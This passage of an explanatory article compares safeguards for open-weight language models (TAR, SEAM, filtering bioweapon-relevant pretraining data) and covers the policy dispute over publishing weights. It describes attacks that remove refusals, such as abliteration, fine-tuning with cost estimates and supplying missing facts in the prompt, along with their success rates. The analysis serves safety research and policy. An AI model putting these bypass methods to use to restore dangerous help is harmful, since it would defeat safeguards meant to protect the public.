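| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

TAR held up much better than SEAM against abliteration, but the attack still made harmful answers about five times as common with TAR. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. An attacker who first found the ten best versions on other requests succeeded on 70% of requests against SEAM and 15% against TAR. Kuo and colleagues also added simulated abliteration to the training, which lowered the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. The gain was modest and, as often happens, the defense came after the attack had been demonstrated.

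### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and SEAM are meant to keep an attacker from bringing out knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the knowledge from the training data. They focused on knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless but related facts as a stand-in.

The researchers' filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The stricter version removed all of them, about 8% of the pre-training text. In the milder version, another program checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

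The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on the dangerous topics. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, but the models recovered little of the missing knowledge. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them, although it quickly undid another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects.

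The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour. A determined group could therefore afford to train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues also ran the attacks themselves, and outside testers have often lowered the figures reported for other defences.

An attacker can get round the filtering by supplying the missing facts. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then put the facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. This is reassuring when the missing information is an isolated fact, but less so if the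 model can combine fifty papers into a plan.

| | TAR | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| What it tries to prevent | Fine-tuning that restores harmful answers | Learning the dangerous facts in the first place |
| Length of the developers' own attacks | Usually 500 steps | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Ways round it | Kinds of fine-tuning it didn't train against; abliteration | Facts in the prompt, especially after fine-tuning |

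Filtering looks like the more durable protection, but it suits some dangers better than others. It can keep facts about a particular virus out of a model. Using it to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks would probably also make the model a worse programmer, since programming and cyberattacks depend on much of the same knowledge.

Filtering may also remove knowledge that honest users need. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on unrelated subjects, but they left virology and medical genetics out of those tests because the subjects overlap with what they had filtered. A hospital that treats infectious diseases would want to know how the model does on those subjects. Finally, a developer can't add this protection to a finished model without repeating the pre-training, which the hospital company could not afford.

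### The dispute over publishing weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that openness was at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

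Both sides have commercial interests, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it and its partners can run.

The case for independent scrutiny is strong. Kuo, Hossain and their colleagues needed the weights to show that safeguards fail, and outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model without its owner's permission. Open models have also helped defenders, as when Hugging Face turned to them after closed models blocked its investigation. But finding a flaw in a published model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep using the old version even after the developer releases a better one.

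Local control matters most to users with sensitive data. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' notes to an outside company. It can also keep using a version it has tested, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a model it serves through an API.

A drawback of open models is the loss of oversight. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported the accounts. If they had used an open model, nobody would have seen the requests. The loss of oversight matters more as open models improve. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks.

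Much of the disagreement is about how much a new release adds to what attackers can already get. If similar models are public, withholding one more protects few people and deprives honest users of something useful. But if the model can do something dangerous that no public model can, the developer can't undo the release. It would therefore be sensible for the developer to remove the refusals from its own copy, by fine-tuning and by abliteration, then measure how much dangerous help that copy gives compared with models already available.

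When the result is unclear, the developer can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are published.
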